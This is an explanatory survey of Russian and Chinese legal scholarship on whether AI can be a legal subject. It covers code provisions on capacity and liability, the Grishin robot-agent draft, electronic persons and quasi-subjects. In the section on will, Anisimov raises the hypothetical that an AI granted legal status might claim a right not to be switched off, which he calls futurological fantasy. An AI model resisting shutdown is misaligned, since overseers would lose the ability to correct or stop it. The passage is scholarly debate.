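# Machine agency and responsibility in Russian and Chinese legal scholarship

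## How Russian and Chinese law decide who can act and who must answer

The legal question of machine agency is whether the law should treat an AI system as something that acts in its own right or as a tool through which people act. Jurists in Russia and China have argued about this since about 2016. They disagree over whether an AI system can hold rights and duties, whether it can form an intention, and who pays or goes to prison when it causes harm. Lawmakers and courts in both countries have recently begun to answer these questions. Nearly all of the argument uses the concepts of subject, object, capacity and fault, which are much older than computers.

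### Codes, decrees and professors

Russia and China both have civil-law systems, which grew out of Roman law and the codes of continental Europe. Judges in these systems start from a written code, whereas in England and the United States earlier judgments bind later courts. "Civil law" also has a narrower meaning, which is the law of property, contracts and compensation between private parties, as opposed to criminal law. A civil code is a code of civil law in this narrower sense.

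According to Max-EuP 2012's *Russian Civil Code*, an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, work on Russia's civil code began shortly after the Soviet Union fell, and a scholarly body, the Research Centre for Private Law under the President, led the drafting. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, adopted the first part on 21 October 1994, as the jurist A. L. Makovsky notes in his preface to the English edition by Zhiltsov and Makovsky (1997). China's parliament adopted its civil code in May 2020, and on 1 January 2021 the code replaced nine separate statutes, including the Marriage Law and the Tort Liability Law.

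Article 3 of the *Civil Code of the Russian Federation*, as translated by Russia's Federal Institute of Industrial Property (FIPS), sets the order of private-law texts below the constitution. Private-law rules in any other federal law must agree with the Code. Presidential decrees may not contradict the Code or other laws, government decisions carry out the texts above them, and ministries may issue private-law rules only where a higher text allows it. Article 3 also requires Parliament to amend the Code through a separate law, not as part of a law on another subject. So a statute on AI, such as the one that the president signed on 26 July 2026, could not itself add robots to the Code's list of persons. Where a treaty that Russia has joined differs from the Code, courts apply the treaty, unless that would contradict the constitution.

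In China, the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes laws, the State Council (the central government) issues administrative regulations, and ministries and agencies issue administrative measures. A rule's rank affects whether breaking it voids a contract. Under Article 153 of the Chinese Code, a contract that breaks a mandatory rule in a law or an administrative regulation is normally void. The article does not mention agency measures, so breaching one does not by itself void a contract, though a court can still void a contract that offends public order.

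The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, adds two more kinds of text. Its formal judicial interpretations bind the lower courts. Its "opinions", including the guidance on AI disputes of 7 September 2026, are policy documents. The lawyer Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that such opinions create no new law but guide courts in applying existing statutes, and that they carry significant practical authority. This is presumably because they come from the court at the top of the judicial hierarchy.

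Other texts matter even though they have no legal force. Chinese professors publish complete draft statutes, hoping that legislators will borrow from them. In Russia, an advisory council to the president on civil legislation, made up largely of senior private-law scholars and judges, gives expert opinions on bills that would affect the Civil Code. Parliament can ignore these opinions, but a negative one is awkward for a bill's sponsors. One commentary, Alekseev, Baigusheva and colleagues (2025), explains the Russian Code article by article for practising lawyers and students. Its editor, G. A. Gadzhiev, is a professor and a retired judge of the Constitutional Court. Lawyers call this body of writing, which systematises and interprets the law, legal doctrine.

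### Subjects, objects and the odd case of the company

A legal subject is anyone or anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. A legal object is a thing, work or service over which subjects hold rights. If Anna owns a bicycle, she is the subject and the bicycle is the object, even if the bicycle has a computer.

Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020) names three kinds of subject: natural persons (humans), legal persons and unincorporated organisations. Legal persons include companies, foundations and state organs. Each has its own name, governance structure and assets, and is liable for its debts with those assets. Unincorporated organisations, such as partnerships, do business in their own name, but their founders have unlimited liability for debts the organisation cannot pay. The subjects in the Russian Civil Code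 are humans, legal entities and the state. Under Article 124, the Russian Federation, its regions and its municipalities take part in private dealings on equal terms with humans and legal entities.

Neither list includes machines or ends with "and others". The Chinese examples of unincorporated organisations do end with "and the like", but anything added under that phrase would still have to be a registered organisation whose founders are liable for its debts.

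English translations obscure what the debate is about. The bilingual text from China Justice Observer (2020) translates the Chinese *minshi zhuti* as "persons of the civil law", while the translation in FAO's *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* uses "civil entities". The term literally means "civil subject" and contains no word for a person. Chinese jurists who ask whether AI can be a *zhuti* are therefore asking whether it can be a subject in civil law, not whether it is like a human being.

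Article 128 of the Russian Civil Code lists the objects of civil rights, including things, money, digital rights, services, intellectual property and intangible goods. In China, the provisions on objects are more scattered, and Article 127 of the Civil Code leaves data and online virtual assets to special laws. AI systems currently count as objects. Vasilevskaya (2025), in *The Digitalisation of Objects of Civil Circulation*, groups AI and its technologies with cryptocurrency and the digital rouble.

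Animals are a useful comparison for machines because Russian law has not treated their autonomy as enough to make them legal subjects. A dog learns, chooses and moves about on its own, but Article 137 of the Russian Civil Code applies the rules on property to it. The same article forbids owners to treat it cruelly, which protects the dog without giving it rights.

Legal personality is the status of being a legal subject. Lawyers in both countries divide it into the capacity to hold rights, the capacity to act, and the capacity to answer for wrongs. People acquire these capacities at different times. A four-year-old in Shanghai can inherit a flat, but only her guardian can sell it for her. If she breaks a neighbour's window, compensation comes out of her own assets if she has any, and her guardian pays the rest. Chinese children gain a limited capacity to act at eight and normally full capacity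 at eighteen. In Russia a six-year-old can make small everyday purchases, and from fourteen a minor is personally liable for harm. Personality can also be limited to certain purposes. Under Article 16 of the Chinese Civil Code, a fetus can inherit and receive gifts, but if it is stillborn, it is treated as never having had that capacity.

A company can hold rights, make contracts and pay damages even though it is not a human being. This works because it has its own property, from which creditors can be paid, and a public register shows that it exists. Humans also act for it. Under Article 61 of the Chinese Civil Code, the company bears the consequences of what its legal representative does in its name.

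Supporters of legal personality for AI argue that companies prove a legal person need not be conscious. Opponents reply that there are people behind every company decision. In *AI through the Prism of Its Legal Personality*, Yapryntsev, Khmelevskoi and Kalashnikov (2025) describe a Russian version of this dispute. Some writers ask how an AI system's will, if it has one, relates to the wills of its developer and owner. Others, including Kibalnik and Volosyuk (2018), would drop the word "will" as metaphysical, because they think decisions about personality depend mainly on public interests.

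### Making promises and paying for harm

A declaration of intent is an expression of will that the law treats as binding, such as making an offer or a promise, or pressing "buy" on a railway's website. Under Article 143 of the Chinese Code, a transaction is valid if the person has the required capacity, the intent is genuine, and the content breaks no mandatory rule and does not offend public order or good morals. Under Article 158 of the Russian Code, where an oral deal would be enough, so is conduct that clearly shows the will to make a deal, as when a customer silently puts a loaf and some coins on the counter. Each of these acts expresses a person's will, and for electronic contracts Article 160 of the Russian Code requires a method that reliably identifies that person.

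The rules on compensation differ mainly in what the victim or the defendant has to prove.

Fault liability is a duty to compensate that arises only if the defendant acted intentionally or negligently. For example, a cyclist who knocks down a pedestrian while looking at his phone must pay because he was careless. In China, the pedestrian ordinarily has to prove the carelessness. Zhao reports that the Supreme People's Court has made this the default for harm involving AI.

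When the law presumes fault, the defendant must prove that they were not at fault. Under Article 1253 of China's Civil Code, for example, if a flowerpot falls from a balcony and injures someone, the flat's owner or user pays unless they can prove that they were not at fault. Chinese courts may presume fault only where a law provides for it, but in Russia this is the general rule. Under Article 1064 of FIPS's *Civil Code of the Russian Federation Part Two*, whoever caused the harm escapes liability only by proving that they were not to blame. A pedestrian hit by a cyclist would therefore have to prove the cyclist's fault in China, while in Russia the cyclist would have to disprove it. This difference could decide AI cases, because the company that runs a system usually holds the evidence about why it did something.

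Strict liability does not require proof of fault. A Russian motorist who hits a pedestrian must pay even if he drove with perfect care. The basis is Article 1079, on the "source of increased danger" ("source of special danger" in the FIPS translation), which covers vehicles, high-voltage electricity, explosives and similar hazards. The keeper of the source is not liable if he proves force majeure or that the victim intended the harm, and a court may reduce the sum if the victim was grossly negligent. Chinese law imposes strict liability only where a statute provides for it, such as for ultra-hazardous activities and pets. The classification can look arbitrary. A dog's keeper is liable for a bite however careful he was, unless he can show that the victim was to blame, but a zoo is not liable if it proves that it managed its animals properly.

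Product liability makes the maker or seller pay for harm from a defective product. In China the victim may claim from either, and the two then settle between themselves who caused the defect. Unlike the Chinese rule, the Russian rule in Article 1095 covers services as well as goods. It applies regardless of fault and includes harm from inadequate information, but it is narrower than the Chinese rule in covering only customers who bought for consumption and not for business. Most people use a chatbot as an online service, so the difference in whether services are covered is likely to matter.

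### Three meanings of "agency"

In English, "agency" can mean the ability to act on one's own. The closest legal notion is capacity to act, *deesposobnost'* in Russian and *xingwei nengli* in Chinese. "Agency" can also mean legal representation, in which one person makes a contract for another, as when a letting agent signs a lease for a landlord. The word now has a technical sense too, because software that carries out multi-step tasks, such as booking a whole trip, is called an "AI agent".

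Chinese uses different words for legal representation (*daili*) and an AI agent (*zhinengti*, literally "intelligent body"), so the two are hard to confuse. In Russian, the noun *agent* can mean either software or a party to the agency contract ("brokerage contract" in the FIPS translation) in Article 1005 of the Civil Code. The agent in that contract must be a legal subject, human or corporate, so a program does not qualify just because it is called an agent. An agent who deals with a third party in his own name acquires the rights and duties himself, and the contract ends if he dies or loses his legal capacity. Article 173 of the Chinese Code has a similar rule on termination for representatives.

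| English | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Legal subject | *sub"ekt prava* | *falü zhuti* 法律主体 |
| Legal object | *ob"ekt prava* | *falü keti* 法律客体 |
| Legal personality | *pravosub"ektnost'* | *zhuti zige* 主体资格 |
| Capacity to hold rights | *pravosposobnost'* | *quanli nengli* 权利能力 |
| Capacity to act | *deesposobnost'* | *xingwei nengli* 行为能力 |
| Capacity to answer for wrongs | *deliktosposobnost'* | *zeren nengli* 责任能力 |
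| Declaration of intent | *voleiz"yavlenie* | *yisi biaoshi* 意思表示 |
| Fault | *vina* | *guocuo* 过错 |
| Strict liability | *otvetstvennost' bez viny* | *wuguocuo zeren* 无过错责任 |
| Legal representation | *predstavitel'stvo* | *daili* 代理 |
| AI agent | *II-agent* | *zhinengti* 智能体 |

### Why doctrine matters before legislatures act

A court cannot refuse to decide a case because no statute deals with AI. Under Article 6 of the Russian Civil Code, where no statute, contract or custom covers a dispute, the judge applies the rules for similar relations or, failing those, general principles and the requirements of good faith, reasonableness and justice. Chinese judges may apply custom under Article 10 of their Civil Code. Much then depends on what counts as similar. Suppose a delivery robot runs over someone's foot. If the robot is like a car, a Russian court will hold its keeper strictly liable.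 If it is like an ordinary product, the maker or seller pays for a defect. If it is like an employee, the employer pays. If it is like a small child, the person in the parent's position can avoid liability under Russian law by proving that he was not at fault. The codes contain a rule for each of these cases but none for choosing among them, so legal scholars address which analogy should apply.

Russian legal scholars have filled gaps in the Civil Code before. Article 1079 gives only a sample list of dangerous sources (Bidyanova 2023), and the civil-law scholar O. A. Krasavchikov sorted the rest into physical, chemical, physico-chemical and biological groups. His scheme is based on kinds of energy, and software does not obviously fit any of the four groups, so a jurist who wants to add AI to the list has to stretch the scheme or replace it. The literature offers even less guidance on legal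 personality. Yapryntsev and colleagues start from the absence of any unified doctrinal approach, which leaves a judge who consults the literature with several competing answers.

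## The Russian debate on whether AI can be a legal subject

### A bill for robot-agents

In December 2016, the law firm Dentons drafted amendments to the Civil Code on robots, the first concrete text in the Russian debate over the legal status of AI. The amendments were the idea of Dmitry Grishin, founder of the investment fund Grishin Robotics and chairman of the board of the internet company Mail.Ru Group. Dentons (2017) named Grishin Robotics as the client, although Australasian Lawyer's *A law firm has composed a draft law for Russia* described the draft as one the Russian government meant to enact early in 2017. The bill never became law.

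*The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Filipova and Koroteev, 2023) describes the draft as treating robots in general as a special form of property, with the rules on animals as a possible model. An owner could also turn a robot into a "robot-agent" if its design suited it to taking part in commerce. The robot-agent would have separate property and answer for its debts with that property. It could acquire rights and duties in its own name and, where a statute allowed, be a party to a civil case. The drafters had in effect adapted the definition of a legal entity in Article 48 of the Civil Code, which uses nearly the same words to describe an organisation.

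The proposed rules on robots would not have applied to a program that can act without full human control unless it was part of a separate device built for physical action. A delivery robot could therefore have become a robot-agent, but a share-trading program could not, which is odd because the trading program would have more use for property of its own. Filipova and Koroteev object that a very capable AI might exist only as software and direct less capable machines.

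V. V. Arkhipov and V. B. Naumov both worked at St Petersburg State University and at Dentons, the firm behind the bill. In *Artificial intelligence and autonomous devices in legal context* (2017), they noted that Russia had no systematic research on the law of robotics and called for a roadmap. The same year they published an article on will and legal personality, which later writers have interpreted in opposite ways. Filipova and Koroteev credit them with the idea that advanced AI is a special kind of property, "property able to act autonomously". Rybin (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligence in the Light of the Concepts of Roman Law*, puts them among the writers who would treat AI as a legal entity, since a company is a fiction too. The bill was compatible with both readings. Uvarkin (2026), in *The Autonomy of a Person and the Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Systems*,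 recalls that Arkhipov and Naumov also saw a difficulty with comparing AI to a company, because a company is an intellectual construction, whereas a robot is a program inside a thing.

G. A. Gadzhiev, the retired Constitutional Court judge, took up the term "robot-agent" in 2018 and asked that year, with E. A. Voinikanis, whether a robot could be a legal subject. In *Legal personality of robots* (2026), Anisimov cites both and writes that Russian proposals for a robotics law never aimed at full legal personality and mostly tried to clarify the robot's status as an object. That description fits the ordinary robots in Grishin's draft but fits the robot-agent poorly, since a robot-agent would own property, owe debts and be able to go to court, which are most of the legal capacities a company has.

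### Electronic persons and cyber-entities

P. M. Morkhat gave the idea a more general form. His "electronic person" is a legal image, partly a fiction like the company, and its personality varies with the AI system's purpose and abilities. The system would be controlled and managed separately from its developer, owner or operator. A public register would list electronic persons, and a precise list of each one's powers would let the state and the owner see whether it had gone beyond its program. E. V. Vavilin adds that an AI system would begin as its developers' intellectual property and, after certification and state registration, become a person with special capacity, able to act only for set purposes. Russian law already gives the same limited capacity to unitary enterprises, a type of state-owned firm.

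Supporters mostly want AI to be a legal subject for practical reasons. Suppose a drone changes its behaviour through learning and injures someone in a way that neither its owner nor its developer could foresee. Anisimov describes the supporters' solution, in which the victim sues the drone as an electronic person and a compulsory insurance fund pays, so nobody has to trace a long chain of fault. Supporters also expect programs to trade on exchanges and manage property with less and less human involvement, and they want the programs themselves to be able to be parties to the contracts.

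Filipova and Koroteev warn that authors with quite different theories use the term "electronic person", so the term alone is not enough to tell how much legal personality a writer has in mind. A few writers go much further than Morkhat. A. V. Nechkin argues that if intelligence is what sets humans apart, other sufficiently intelligent beings might also count as persons, and the Russian constitution does not define "person". Writers in this camp have proposed giving AI rights to freedom, self-improvement, free speech and access to electricity, as well as protection of its program code against interference.

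Filipova and Koroteev consider all this legally unrealistic, partly because they see consciousness as a poor test of legal personality. Children are fully conscious but have limited capacity, and Roman slaves were conscious but had almost none. A patient in a coma shows no consciousness but keeps full legal personality. If the law made consciousness the criterion, someone would have a ground for taking that personality away.

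Skorobogatov and Krasnov (2023) use a different name, "cyber-entity", in *Law nature of artificial intelligence*. They class a system that only processes or reproduces information as an object, while one that generates information and takes part in communication comes close to being a subject. They propose a third kind of subject for these systems, beside individuals and legal entities. A cyber-entity, as they define it, must grasp the facts of a situation, understand the social danger of its acts and omissions, control its behaviour and have a real choice. These are roughly the intellectual and volitional abilities that lawyers look for when they decide whether a person is sane or legally capable. A chatbot generates information and communicates, so it fits the classification, but it may not meet the definition, because the two sides dispute whether it understands social danger.

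Skorobogatov and Krasnov state openly what would follow from recognising AI as a legal subject. Lawyers would have to give up the assumption that law is made by and for humans. AI systems would become a second source of legal norms, and there might be separate courts for disputes between cyber-entities. They also ask whether AI is equal to humans, and in some cases morally superior, because it has no bodily needs to satisfy by immoral means. They think a clear procedure for recognising AI as a subject would remove the danger of its enslaving humanity, because AI would then recognise the rule of law. This is hard to believe, since humans are legal subjects and often break the law.

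### Quasi-subjects, old and new

Other writers look for a status between subject and object, such as the quasi-subject, which has some elements of legal personality but cannot be a full subject. Filipova and Koroteev borrow the word "gradient" for this kind of status from Diana Mocanu of Leuven University. Under a gradient approach, lawmakers would assemble a set of rights and duties for a particular purpose, above some minimum, without deciding once and for all whether AI is a person. Filipova and Koroteev themselves propose adding AI systems to the Civil Code's list of objects and also treating some of them, depending on their function, as "electronic agents". Unlike Grishin's robot-agent, an electronic agent could be pure software. It would have certain rights and could perform certain duties, but a human would ultimately answer for its actions. Filipova and Koroteev consider full electronic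 persons premature at least until there is "strong" AI, by which they mean AI comparable to human intelligence.

Tiutcheva (2022) takes a similar view in *Legal Personality of an "Electronic Person"*. She compares AI with humans and companies, argues that neither kind of legal personality can be applied to AI in full, and concludes that under present conditions the electronic person is closest to a quasi-subject.

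In Filipova and Koroteev's account, an electronic agent gets its powers when whoever creates or registers the system concludes a "de facto one-sided" agency contract with it. But a party to an agency contract must already be a legal subject, so the contract cannot make the system one. Only a statute could do that. Such a statute would need a reason, and the most popular one, compensation for harm, no longer applies if a human is ultimately liable.

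Rybin's historical example of a quasi-subject is the Roman slave. Roman law formally treated slaves as things, but the jurist Gaius also classed them as persons, using the word *persona*, which originally meant an actor's mask. Masters wanted to profit from their slaves' intelligence, so the law worked around the formal rule by letting a slave manage and trade with a fund, the *peculium*, that the master had provided. The slave's debts were "natural obligations", which meant that nobody could sue the slave for them, but anyone who paid one could not get the money back. Creditors could sue the master, who was liable only up to the amount of the fund. Slaves ran estates and captained merchant ships on this basis.

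Rybin thinks AI could formally be an object yet still create legal effects for its owner or user. He cites in support the jurist V. N. Durdenevsky, who in 1918 classed children, embryos, animals and Roman slaves as "reduced subjects". Rybin would make the reduced status of present-day AI permanent, unlike a child's, which ends with adulthood.

Rybin's views on who should pay fit poorly with the Roman slave model and don't depend on it. Under that model, the master was liable only up to the size of the fund. Rybin prefers to hold the producer liable for any harm that an autonomous system causes, unless the victim, a third party or force majeure was to blame. A little later he writes that liability should depend on what the producer knew or should have known, which is a much lighter burden.

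Rybin also reports objections from critics such as Klaus Heine, who points out that slaves were real people with thoughts and emotions and could do a wider range of things than AI can do by itself. Rybin answers that a lack of emotion does not cancel the likeness to human thinking, and that some systems already far exceed ordinary human skills. Events have favoured Rybin on the range of abilities. The ethical objection is harder to answer, because if AI ever became a rational being, the slave model would put it in a position that modern law regards as intolerable for any such being. Rybin replies that AI now only imitates human thought, and that strong AI would force jurists to rethink the whole concept of a subject. His model therefore works only for AI that has no mind of its own.

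All these schemes assume that legal personality can be divided into parts. *Deconstruction of the Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligence* (Stepanov, 2021) traces how jurists came to think so. Nineteenth-century German theorists tied a right to the will of the person who held it, so a thing could not hold one. Savigny, one of these theorists, wrote that every individual human, and only the individual human, has legal capacity, although he accepted that the law could extend it to legal entities. The will theory later collapsed. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld broke rights into simpler relations, such as a claim that another person act in a certain way, or a power to change someone's legal position. Jurists could then describe animals and AI as holding some of these relations.

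Stepanov, as Rybin summarises him, objects to this flexibility because "legal subject" is a fundamental concept, and if its content changes with the context, lawyers will struggle to separate its active elements from its passive ones. For example, one could say that a dog has a claim not to be beaten. This is passive, because the dog only receives protection, whereas making a contract is active. A writer who calls AI a "subject" because it could have something of the passive kind may then find it natural to let it make contracts too.

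The law already gives children legal capacities one at a time, and this confuses nobody because the Civil Code sets out what they can do at each age. Stepanov's objection is therefore weak against a proposal that lists the capacities it would grant. It is stronger against Filipova and Koroteev's proposal, since they say that an electronic agent would have "certain" rights and duties but do not list them.

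### Sukhanov on property

E. A. Sukhanov of Moscow State University argues, without relying on consciousness, that AI can only be an object. In *A Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Law Issues of Digitalization* (2026), which grew out of an April 2026 conference talk, he attacks the March 2026 draft of the Russian AI law. Almost the only merit he finds in the draft is that it does not make AI a subject. He regards AI as a known type of computer program, protected by copyright, and thinks lay people imagine it is more than that because they hear the word "intelligence" and overlook the word "artificial".

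Sukhanov argues that private law exists for people and organisations that make deals and must bear the consequences, which they can do because they own property. Legal equality, freedom of contract and the free exercise of rights all presuppose participants with their own property. A company, which he calls a "virtual" subject, can take part because its property is separate from that of its founders, whom creditors generally cannot pursue. An AI system owns nothing, so he concludes that it cannot, in principle, have personality in civil law. He suspects that the proposals to grant it personality are motivated by developers' and operators' wish to shift their own liability onto the machine.

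The fact that an AI system owns nothing does not make it impossible in principle for it to be a legal subject. It owns nothing because the law does not let it own anything, and the same was true of every company before it was registered. Parliament could give an AI system a fund. Grishin's draft already provided for separate property, and the insurance fund that Anisimov describes would serve the same purpose.

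Only a condition and a warning remain of Sukhanov's argument, and the warning is stronger. Suppose an AI system with a fund of 5 million roubles causes 40 million roubles of damage. If the system alone is liable, the victims lose 35 million. If the operator must cover the shortfall, the victims are compensated in full, but they could have sued the operator directly. Supporters of AI personality can say that a single defendant spares the victim an inquiry into who was at fault. Strict liability for the operator does that too, and Sukhanov would apply it by treating AI as a source of increased danger. Insurance does not require legal personality either, since Russian motorists must insure against the harm their cars cause even though cars are not legal persons.

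One could reply that developers can already escape liability without electronic persons by putting a risky system into a subsidiary. Russian law lets founders set up a limited liability company with 10,000 roubles of capital. Uvarkin uses the same fact to argue against electronic persons. He writes that companies already exist to separate property and carry liability, and that nobody has shown they do this badly for AI. In his view, a second legal device with the same function would only release the people who actually caused the harm.

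The electronic person would also be worse for victims than a company. People run a company, and under Article 53.1 of the Civil Code directors who act in bad faith or unreasonably must compensate it for its losses, which can leave more money for creditors to recover. Morkhat's electronic person would be managed separately from its developer, owner and operator, so unless the statute appointed a human manager, nobody would be liable in the way a director is.

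Anisimov reports another attempt to find the missing property, in Laptev's *The Concept of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability for Its Work* (2019), which argues that a robot resembles a company in several ways. It can have a registration, a number and a field of activity. It has assets because it is itself worth money, and the state can punish it by switching it off, modifying it or scrapping it. But the robot's value belongs to its owner, who bears the loss if the state scraps it, and a scrapped robot cannot compensate anyone.

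### Uvarkin on will

Many Russian jurists hold that AI cannot be a legal subject because it lacks will. V. D. Zorkin, who chairs the Constitutional Court, said at a legal forum in 2024 that AI cannot be considered a subject without will and interest. The civil-law scholar S. V. Sarbash argued, conversely, that if robots come to have free will and interests, civil law will have a new subject.

Uvarkin, who heads a Moscow law firm, defends this view most fully. He distinguishes technical autonomy from personal autonomy. Technical autonomy is a machine's ability to work for some time without outside control once someone has switched it on. Personal autonomy, a concept he takes from Rousseau and Kant, is the ability to give oneself a law and act on it. A person with personal autonomy can examine her own motives, prefer some to others, and set herself problems that have no single right answer,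 such as where to spend the summer. Legal blame requires personal autonomy, which is why threats, deception and mental illness affect responsibility.

Uvarkin accepts that AI already exceeds humans in computing and analytical power, but he does not think growing ability proves autonomy. The evidence he would accept is conscious disobedience by someone who understands the consequences. He discusses two Facebook chatbots that developed their own language in 2017 while negotiating with each other. They had found a better way to do the task their developers had set. He writes that refusing the task would have been a sign of autonomy, but the chatbots did not refuse it.

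He finds the same pattern in trading robots, which follow a strategy that someone has built in. When an investment adviser uses one, it works within the client's risk profile, orders go to the broker in the client's name, and a human can switch the robot off or require approval for each trade. The Bank of Russia treats such robots as computer programs that advisers use.

The disobedience test is less decisive than it looks, since today's chatbots often refuse requests, usually because their developers trained them to. Uvarkin could say that such refusals are just more programming, but then both obedience and refusal would be evidence that a machine lacks autonomy, and it is hard to say what observation would ever be evidence that it has it. He faces a similar problem with humans. The neurobiologist Robert Sapolsky argues that biology and upbringing determine all human choices. Uvarkin replies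 briefly that this cannot explain complex acts such as self-sacrifice, but he asserts this more than he argues for it.

People without personal autonomy pose a further problem for Uvarkin. Rybin mentions the adult whom a court has declared incapable and who depends entirely on a guardian, yet remains a legal subject. Uvarkin can answer that autonomy is also a value on which human rights rest, and that the law extends respect for it to every human being. But this makes being human the criterion, so comparing the abilities of humans and machines no longer settles whether AI can be a legal subject.

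Companies have no mind either, but Uvarkin sides with those who reply that a company's will always comes from human beings. Filipova and Koroteev agree, and add that an AI system may make decisions with no human involvement after its creation. This is a problem for supporters of the company analogy. An AI system under close human control resembles a company, but the humans can answer for it, so legal personality adds little. A system that really decides for itself may leave a gap in liability for personality to fill, but it no longer resembles a company.

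This does not prove that a subject must have a will. Kibalnik and Volosyuk, who want to drop the word, could point to the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which Anisimov cites as a natural object with the status of a legal person. The river has no will, and humans represent it in court. Lawmakers gave it personality to protect an ecosystem. Anisimov therefore asks whether there is an interest that deserves protection and whether society needs a new legal subject to protect it. In his view, AI has no interests apart from those of developers, users and the public. Uvarkin also relies on this point. He grants that an AI with its own will and interests is possible in theory, but says that creating one would not serve human society. He opposes personality today less because of Kant than because he sees no task that only an electronic person could perform.

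Part of Anisimov's own case concerns the rights that come with legal status. He asks what would stop courts that allow companies some constitutional rights from extending such rights to AI. A system might then claim something like a right not to be switched off. He calls this futurological fantasy for now, but it is a reason for caution about any status first introduced for the convenience of victims.

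### Where opinion stands

According to Anisimov's survey, most Russian scholars oppose legal personality for robots under present conditions. They argue that the technology is not advanced enough and that robots cannot freely express a will. Many do not rule it out for the future. Anisimov wants compulsory insurance and a presumption that the producer was at fault. He would accept robots at most as quasi-subjects, supervised by a human in a role much like a guardian's.

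A survey like Anisimov's can show which arguments scholars are making and how they answer each other, but not how common each position is. Anisimov lists 17 works from a literature that Uvarkin puts at hundreds of publications. Anisimov does not say how he chose them or count how many take each position. Even a full count would measure only the opinions of people who write articles on robots and legal personality, and judges who find the question silly are unlikely to write them.

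Classifying each author would also be hard. Rybin lists Filipova and Koroteev among those who consider personality for AI inexpedient, yet they propose a quasi-subject, much as he does. The size of the majority therefore depends on whether they are counted as opponents or as supporters of partial personality. Reviewers also disagree about which model is popular. Filipova and Koroteev write that treating AI like a company has considerable support among those who accept personality, while Rybin finds that the idea has not caught on and that the electronic person is more popular. A better survey would record which capacities each article would give an AI system and who would pay for the harm it does, whatever label the article uses.

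## The Chinese debate on whether AI can be a legal subject

### An ambiguous clause in the 2017 plan

The Chinese debate grew rapidly after a clause appeared in a government plan, whereas the Russian debate began with a law firm's draft. On 20 July 2017 the State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, a strategy for research, industry and infrastructure with a few paragraphs on law. One clause directed the government to clarify the AI *falü zhuti* (legal subject) and the related rights, duties and responsibilities. English readers can easily miss this clause because DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017) translates the phrase as "the main body of AI".

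The Chinese phrase translates literally as "AI legal subject", and it does not mark the plural or show how "AI" relates to "legal subject". The clause may therefore mean that lawmakers should decide whether AI is a legal subject, or that they should decide which legal subjects (developers, owners, users) hold the rights and duties where AI is involved. The context favours the second reading, since the same sentence calls for a system of accountability and the next covers safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots. Guo Shaofei (2018) adopted the first reading in *On the "Electronic Person" as a Legal Subject* and proposed a new kind of legal subject in response to the clause.

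Many articles followed. Liu Yanhong (2019), in *A Critique of Anti-Intellectualism in Legal Research on AI*, dates an explosion of such work in criminal law, her field, to 2017 and thinks the plan may have set it off. Parliament was also preparing the Civil Code, and Wang Liming (2018), in *New Challenges to Civil Law Scholarship in the Age of AI*, urged the drafters to respond to AI and leave room for it. A new kind of civil subject was plausible at the time. The General Principles of 1986 had recognised only citizens and legal persons, and legislators added unincorporated organisations in 2017, according to a 2026 survey by Meta-Guide. But unincorporated organisations were another way for people to act together, and the Code of 2020 kept the same three kinds of subject.

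### Who belongs to which camp

Chinese surveys usually sort the literature into three positions. Wang Chunmei and Wang Jingjing (2022), in *The construction of artificial intelligence private legal personality system*, call them full, limited and no qualification. Supporters of full qualification would recognise "strong" AI, which is still hypothetical, as a legal subject. Supporters of limited qualification hold that AI resembles humans enough to be a legal subject but differs enough to need a reduced status. Opponents of any qualification classify AI as a legal object.

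Feng Jie (2019), in *Jurisprudential Reflections on the Status of AI as a Legal Subject*, also finds three camps but divides them differently. Feng counts Yuan Zeng, who proposed limited personality in 2017, as a supporter, though Yuan describes his own view as a compromise between affirmation and denial. Feng's opponents include Wu Handong, who regards a robot as neither a living human nor a body of humans with a will of its own. Feng places Yi Jiming in the middle, for holding that AI is too intelligent to be a thing but too clearly in the service of humans to be a person. The Wangs' middle camp accepts AI as a legal subject and Feng's does not, so adding up "moderates" across surveys would combine scholars who disagree on the main question.

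The meaning of "strong AI" also varies. Guo means AI at the human level, while Feng means any system that works out its own rules from examples through deep learning, which would include a photo-sorting program trained this way. Liu Xianquan, writing on criminal law, means a system that can understand and control its conduct outside its programming. Scholars who agree that strong AI should be a legal subject may therefore mean quite different systems.

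### Limited persons and electronic persons

In *Revisiting the Legal Personality of AI from the Functional Perspective* (2020), Yuan looks at how the law gradually extended personality, above all to companies, and concludes that it did so each time to meet a practical need. He argues that AI raises similar needs over compensation, capacity and intellectual property, so the law may give it as much personality as those needs require. Yuan then makes "piercing the AI veil" the primary rule for liability. In company law, piercing the veil is the exceptional step by which a court makes shareholders pay the company's debts, typically because they abused the corporate form. Under Yuan's rule, courts would routinely hold the people behind the AI liable. This protects victims from the danger that Sukhanov saw in Russian proposals, but it leaves the AI's personality almost no role in compensating them.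 The personality would have to prove useful in contracts or intellectual property.

Yang Lixin, one of China's best-known civil-law scholars, coined the term "artificial quasi-personality" (*rengong lei renge*) in 2018. Despite the term, Yang classifies intelligent robots as things and applies product liability when they injure someone. Under his approach, robots have less legal capacity than a Russian quasi-subject.

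Guo goes furthest and thinks present-day AI is already autonomous enough to justify a new status, that of electronic person. Guo defines an electronic person as a machine or system built with electronic technology that has features of human intelligence and acts autonomously. Unlike the robot-agent in Grishin's bill, it needs no body. Guo distinguishes it from the "electronic agent" of American e-commerce statutes, a program such as a cash machine that completes transactions without human review, because such a program follows fixed steps and makes no decisions.

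To show that the idea is practical, Guo points to four foreign precedents:

- In 2010 Paro, a Japanese robot seal used in care homes, received a family register entry that named its inventor as its father.
- In 2016 the US road safety agency told Google that it could regard a self-driving system as the "driver" under federal vehicle standards.
- In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, a status of electronic person for the most sophisticated robots.
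- In October 2017 Saudi Arabia declared Sophia, a humanoid robot, a citizen.

None of these let a machine own anything or pay anyone. The American letter interpreted one word in technical standards, and the European resolution called for a study of options. The Wangs make a similar mistake when they list Russia's "Grishin Act" among foreign legislation, although it never got beyond a draft.

Guo also sees an advantage in making the people behind an electronic person liable for harm only indirectly and to a reduced extent, since this would encourage the development of AI. Sukhanov suspected Russian supporters of wanting this same reduction in liability, which Guo openly proposes as industrial policy. It can be defended on those grounds, but victims would then bear part of the cost of subsidizing AI.

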